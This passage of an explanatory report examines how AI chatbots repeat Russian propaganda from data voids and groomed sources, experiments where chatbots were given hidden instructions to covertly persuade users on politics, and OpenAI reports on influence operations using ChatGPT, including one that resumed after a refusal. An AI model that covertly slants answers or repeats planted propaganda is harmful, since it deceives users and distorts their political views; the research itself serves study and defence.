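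The models also differ. Nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from Microsoft's Copilot. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. The best model therefore depends on the measure. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark of 60 models in which Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. The grader was also a Claude model, although disinformation experts had checked its judgements. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model through the API, not ChatGPT.

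The eight audits count only errors and sources that help Russia or other hostile states, so none of them measures slant in both directions. A fuller test would include Ukrainian falsehoods, such as the story of the "Ghost of Kyiv", an ace pilot who Ukraine's air force later admitted was a legend. If chatbots repeated pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian falsehoods equally often, the fault would be that they accept online claims too readily, not that they favour Russia.

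Some questions in this field have no factual answer. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked chatbots whether Latvia was right to demolish a Soviet victory monument in Riga. ChatGPT replied in Latvian that the answer depended on one's historical, legal, political and emotional point of view. This is roughly what developers promise on contested questions of value, though a Latvian official might regard it as a concession to the Kremlin.

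### What a rate of 70% means for an ordinary user

GDI's 70% applies only to questions that fall into a data void. Estimating how often users would get such an answer requires knowing how many of their questions fall into one, and no AI company has published that number. The frequencies below are therefore assumptions.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 200 questions a year about the war in Ukraine, and 1% of them, or two questions, concern a void like Volnoye:

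200 × 1% × 70% = 1.4 answers a year that repeat a contested claim

If the chatbot states the claim as fact in 28% to 48% of those answers, as GDI's two models did, the user gets one such answer every 1.5 to 2.5 years.

| Assumed share of questions in a data void | Answers a year that repeat a claim | Of those, answers that state it as fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.04–0.07 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.4–0.7 |
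| 10% | 14 | 4–7 |

The last row might describe someone who follows the front line village by village. The risk is small for most people, but each year a million users like the one in the middle row would together receive between 400,000 and 700,000 false or contested claims stated as fact. The risk also rises in the hours after an event, before reliable reports appear.

If the chatbot repeated propaganda in 1% of its answers to the user's other 198 questions, the user would get about two bad answers a year from them, more than from the data voids. A low error rate on common subjects can therefore do more harm than a very high one on rare subjects, which is a good reason to audit ordinary questions at scale.

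Web traffic records give a partial view of how people actually use chatbots. According to research reported by Espreso, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, a small fraction of the traffic to the major Russian outlets. The count omits people who read an answer without clicking a link, and it includes people who wanted to read RT.

Whether chatbots make the problem worse also depends on what people would use instead. NPR put the same 30 questions to search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than these search results, while the AI summaries shown above the results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave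 useful context.

### Deliberate grooming or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if Pravda had groomed the models, answers to all kinds of questions would link to it. But of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 were replies to prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers to questions about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage were the more likely cause. *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, a later commentary by NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames these gaps.

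This is good evidence that Pravda has not changed what models say about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against grooming through search, because a network that wanted chatbots to cite it would succeed first on subjects that no other sources covered. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies everything, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche stories. That is a reasonable point about intent, but copying everything also fills many data voids by accident, with almost no effort.

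The two explanations are compatible, since a data void explains why a chatbot picks a poor source and a propaganda campaign may explain why the source exists. Whether anyone designed the material for machines is still disputed. Miller argues that the Foundation to Battle Injustice did, partly on the grounds that 98% of its audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, answers that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting by default and that Demos' own release page has it too. If so, the setting doesn't show that the pages were designed for machines. Miller also points to dense statistics, invented chains of attribution and 437 links across sites that support one another. These are better signs of deception, but they would all impress human readers too. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* cites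 leaked documents about a Russian "Project 2026" as a sign that influence campaigns are moving towards the sources AI systems use, though such documents can only show what a campaign intended, not whether it worked.

The Latvian results fit neither explanation well. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions made up most of the rest. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a data void cannot explain them. The rate also didn't rise before the election, as it might have if someone had been running a campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way the assistants select sources. ISD also found few citations of Pravda, with only two links to the network in 300 answers.

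Free access probably also helps propaganda reach search assistants, as it does with training data. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, notes that state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are freely available, unlike most premium newspapers in democracies. A search assistant answering in Russian can easily read TASS, the Russian state news agency, without the help of a hidden network.

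Grooming through training is the hardest kind to test. Waight and colleagues showed that state text can shift a model trained on it, but none of these audits shows that Pravda's articles have shifted a model this way. Asking a model the same questions with search on and off could help distinguish the effects of training from those of search, and flyingpenguin rightly criticizes Demos for not separating the two.

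### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is an exclusion list, which stops a chatbot from reading named sites. GDI tried a list of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one answer with it. The answers agreed with the claim about as often either way (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference). Removing the sites evidently did not remove the claims, which can survive on other sites. In an example from ISD, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani website had reposted. Pravda also keeps adding domains, so any list soon goes out of date.

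Source lists, like filters on training data, require a political choice about whose media to exclude. They can also make answers worse. If a user asks what Russia's defence ministry says about Volnoye, a chatbot that cannot read the ministry's statement may guess.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wants the EU to enforce its ban on RT and Sputnik. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), the group asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets in June and August 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused. Meta AI's refusal shows that blocking is technically possible, but blocking would also prevent a historian or fact-checker from using a chatbot to find out what RT published.

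Labelling keeps the information available. ISD recommends that chatbots either block Russian state sources or state who owns them, and GDI accepts citations of such sites if the answer names the source and gives context. Claude did this for Volnoye, reporting that every account it found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. But a true story covered only by a small local newspaper would get a similar warning. Where the warning appears also matters. When NPR asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented it as a French magazine's report and raised doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph.

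NewsGuard proposes giving models its own data on unreliable sites and false claims. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that this "completely eliminated" false claims in a test about Russian influence operations. NewsGuard sells the data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A filter that lists known falsehoods should also do well on questions about them, and a harder test would use stories that nobody has checked yet.

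More reliable coverage would address the gaps directly. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots are less accurate where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that adding fact-checks to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. But fact-checkers can respond only after a story has appeared, and no newsroom can afford to report on thousands of villages just to say that they have not changed hands. Publishers could also let AI companies read more of their work, but those that charge for access would want to be paid.

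## Slanted answers in persuasion experiments and influence operations

A slant in a chatbot's answers matters most if it changes what people think or do, and audits of answers cannot measure that. Researchers test for this effect by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different slants and comparing their opinions afterwards. AI companies have published accounts of propagandists using their chatbots, and these accounts give some idea of whether anyone has exploited a slant.

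### Short conversations with a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats complete two political tasks with help from GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants and conservative for others, and a neutral version served as the control. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

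In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and gave their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, the conservative chatbot made Democrats more supportive than the neutral one did, and the liberal chatbot made Republicans less supportive. Among Democrats, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger shift to the right by about 2.7.

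On subjects that liberals usually favour, the conservative chatbot reduced support among people in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which moved people in both parties in a liberal direction. The chatbot set up to be neutral may therefore have swayed people, but plain facts could have done the same, since one of these subjects was the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking.

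In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The largest changes came when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's:

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
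| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The figures are average changes in each service's share of the money, in percentage points. Four of the eight differed significantly from the changes in the control group: education for both parties, veterans for Democrats and public safety for Republicans.

The three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different topics. The conservative one wrote more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one wrote more about helping vulnerable residents. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions straight after conversations that averaged five exchanges, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted. The instructions they gave the chatbots also probably produced a stronger slant than most models have by default.

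Two other experiments used models' existing leanings. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had American voters discuss that year's presidential candidates with models that favoured the Democrat. Trump supporters backed him less strongly after five exchanges.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* describes a randomised experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. They moved towards the model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points, an effect at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. Voters who knew language models well or followed the news were no more resistant than others. This is the most direct evidence that a model's ordinary political lean can influence people who discuss politics with it. The effect on party support may be smaller, because the models favoured different parties on different topics.

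Campaigns could also instruct a chatbot to persuade voters. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

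Related research found that the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and also the most misinformation, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025) warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. Giving two campaigns the same chatbot would therefore not guarantee them equal treatment. Nature Asia also notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to a slant hidden in everyday answers.

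### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden slant under more realistic conditions. They built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

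One group used a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. Participants in one of those two groups then each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

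| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the researchers' three-question measure of opinion. The change of 1 percentage point on one of those questions could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to +3.7.

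The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments, partly because those were rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Exposure was even lower before the researchers added an economics story to each user's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

To estimate the effect on people who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the share of people whom the instructions reached:

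0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the average effect but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rarity therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold difference. The remaining factor of five must come from the weaker message, since a passing remark in a conversation about household budgets persuades much less than a sustained argument. Repetition did not make up for this. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

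The result is reassuring about the risk of a company secretly using a chatbot to promote one policy. It is less informative about an ordinary political lean, which affects answers on many subjects and pushes every user in the same direction. A lean also affects answers when users have raised the subject themselves and want to discuss it, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up its policy.

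A side experiment on the same platform came closer to that situation. Before the main test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some people and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. One-sided answers can evidently have a lasting effect when people are already discussing the subject.

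But few conversations are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that last rate, a billion conversations would still include about 100,000 such requests.

### Whether noticing the bias protects people

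In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who used a partisan chatbot recognised that it was biased. Their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as those of people who did not notice. The comparison is weak because the sample was small and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation, when people the chatbot had convinced might have been less likely to call it biased.

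Velez and colleagues' results also suggest that noticing a chatbot's bias is not enough to keep users from being persuaded. Users rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than one that chatted about autumn, by 1.28 standard deviations, but it still changed their views much more than the covert chatbot did.

Knowledge of AI may help a little. In Fisher and colleagues' study, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less on conservative subjects. But the researchers found few other clear differences, and familiarity with language models made no difference in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Velez and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 with more encouraging results. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that language models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand found that a brief lesson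 in AI literacy helps protect people. Teaching people about AI beforehand may therefore work better than relying on them to spot a slant during a conversation.

A chatbot's bias can hurt the company behind it if users notice, even when noticing doesn't protect them from being persuaded. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to call it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers more strongly would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

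### Influence operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes the most detailed descriptions of influence operations that use chatbots, in its reports on accounts it has banned. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far the operation's material has spread, from 1 (least) to 6 (most).

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center recruited local people who did genuine research and apparently knew nothing of the Russian connection. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts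 for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They wrote mostly in Russian and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI rated the campaign 5 and had not previously disrupted one at that level. It found signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not formally attribute the campaign to it.

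The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under the invented names. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. OpenAI traced the accounts to Iran, partly from their Persian prompts, but did not identify who ran them.

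OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The operators wrote prompts in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others came from X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. OpenAI linked the ChatGPT accounts to Rybar by finding exact copies of their output online.

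ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to one request, and OpenAI found six of them on X. Their views ranged from 57, for a post from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for one from an account with more than 600,000 followers. Because the posts were written together, the accounts' existing audiences probably mattered more than the text. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of level 3 because the material had spread across several platforms but no mainstream news outlet had picked it up.

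The same report describes a smaller operation that praised Russia and criticised the West in Africa, which OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta. The user, who sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from a manager, had ChatGPT write social media posts and long articles. Many of these appeared on African news sites under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of such a person in the university's library or Norway's research database, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. One of the operation's Facebook pages had only about 3,000 followers, but OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of level 4 because its articles had reached mainstream media.

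An influence operation can continue after a chatbot refuses to help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's unusual hashtag on several platforms, along with videos that had at most four views. The user's reports also mentioned a website that OpenAI had already connected to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

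According to those reports, 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and teams there had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and its report does not describe anyone altering the models. The user also recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

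OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two more Chinese campaigns. One opposed new data centres in the United States. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT for English-language comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, a concern many Americans already had. The other campaign criticised American technology and tariff policies in several languages. OpenAI gave it the lowest rating because it attracted little or no engagement.

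In August 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. The institute published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that most of the operation's posts had few views and that UNICEF denied the website's claim that it was a partner. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial.

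### What the operators exploited

An influence operation can exploit a model's readiness to write, a slant the model already has, or the sources it consults.

| What the operator exploits | What the operator gains | Known cases | Would it work with a neutral model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to write | Fluent text in many languages, and help with paperwork | All eight campaigns above | Yes |
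| Existing slant | Ordinary answers that already favour the operator's side | None of the eight | No |
| Sources | Answers that repeat the operator's web pages | Possibly the Pravda network and the websites promoting Democratic House candidates | Yes |

As far as the published evidence shows, none of the eight campaigns depended on the model's inherent bias. The operators told ChatGPT what to write, and it produced material for Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns that had little in common politically. An even-handed model that helped every side would have been just as useful to them. Developers can limit this kind of misuse by having models refuse requests for covert campaigns and by banning accounts, but making answers more balanced would not help.

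FOX 10 Phoenix quotes a remark calling it ironic that Chinese operators used American models to write comments about American AI. Their choice suggests that they cared more about fluent English than about a model's politics. But OpenAI's records would not include operators who chose a Chinese model for its slant or because it refused fewer requests.

The clearest way to exploit a slant is to control the model, as someone did by altering Grok's system prompt in May 2025. The operators described in OpenAI's reports did not have the access this requires.

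Outsiders can influence a model's sources much more easily. Velez and colleagues cite a July 2026 New York Times report by Thompson and Hsu that politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them. They add that biased sources could have larger effects than the covert instructions they used. A chatbot that relies on such a source can present a campaign's argument to people who ask about the subject, without the campaign needing its own audience.

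### What company reports cannot show

OpenAI sees only what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so one company may see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI cannot see what an operator does with an open-weight model on their own computer. Someone who wanted to retrain a model to produce propaganda would probably do it that way, so the absence of such cases from OpenAI's reports is only weak evidence that they are rare.

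The reports are also likely to miss attempts to influence a chatbot's sources, because publishing thousands of web pages for chatbots to find does not require a ChatGPT account. Outside audits of answers and citations are better at detecting such attempts, though they rarely reveal who published the pages or why.

Some of the evidence comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI checked some claims against public posts but says it could not prove or disprove all of them. Outsiders can look up a hashtag or an article, but they cannot inspect the account data used to attribute an operation.

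OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it sometimes has an interest in the subject. For example, it depends on new data centres, so it benefits if Americans associate opposition to them with China. Its report on the data centre campaign may still be accurate, but the campaign's existence is not evidence either way on whether data centres raise electricity bills.

The Breakout Scale measures how widely material spreads, not how many people it persuades. A false claim that draws an official denial may have convinced many people or none. OpenAI could count the 150,000 views of the most popular Rybar post, but it had no control group to test whether the post changed anyone's opinion.
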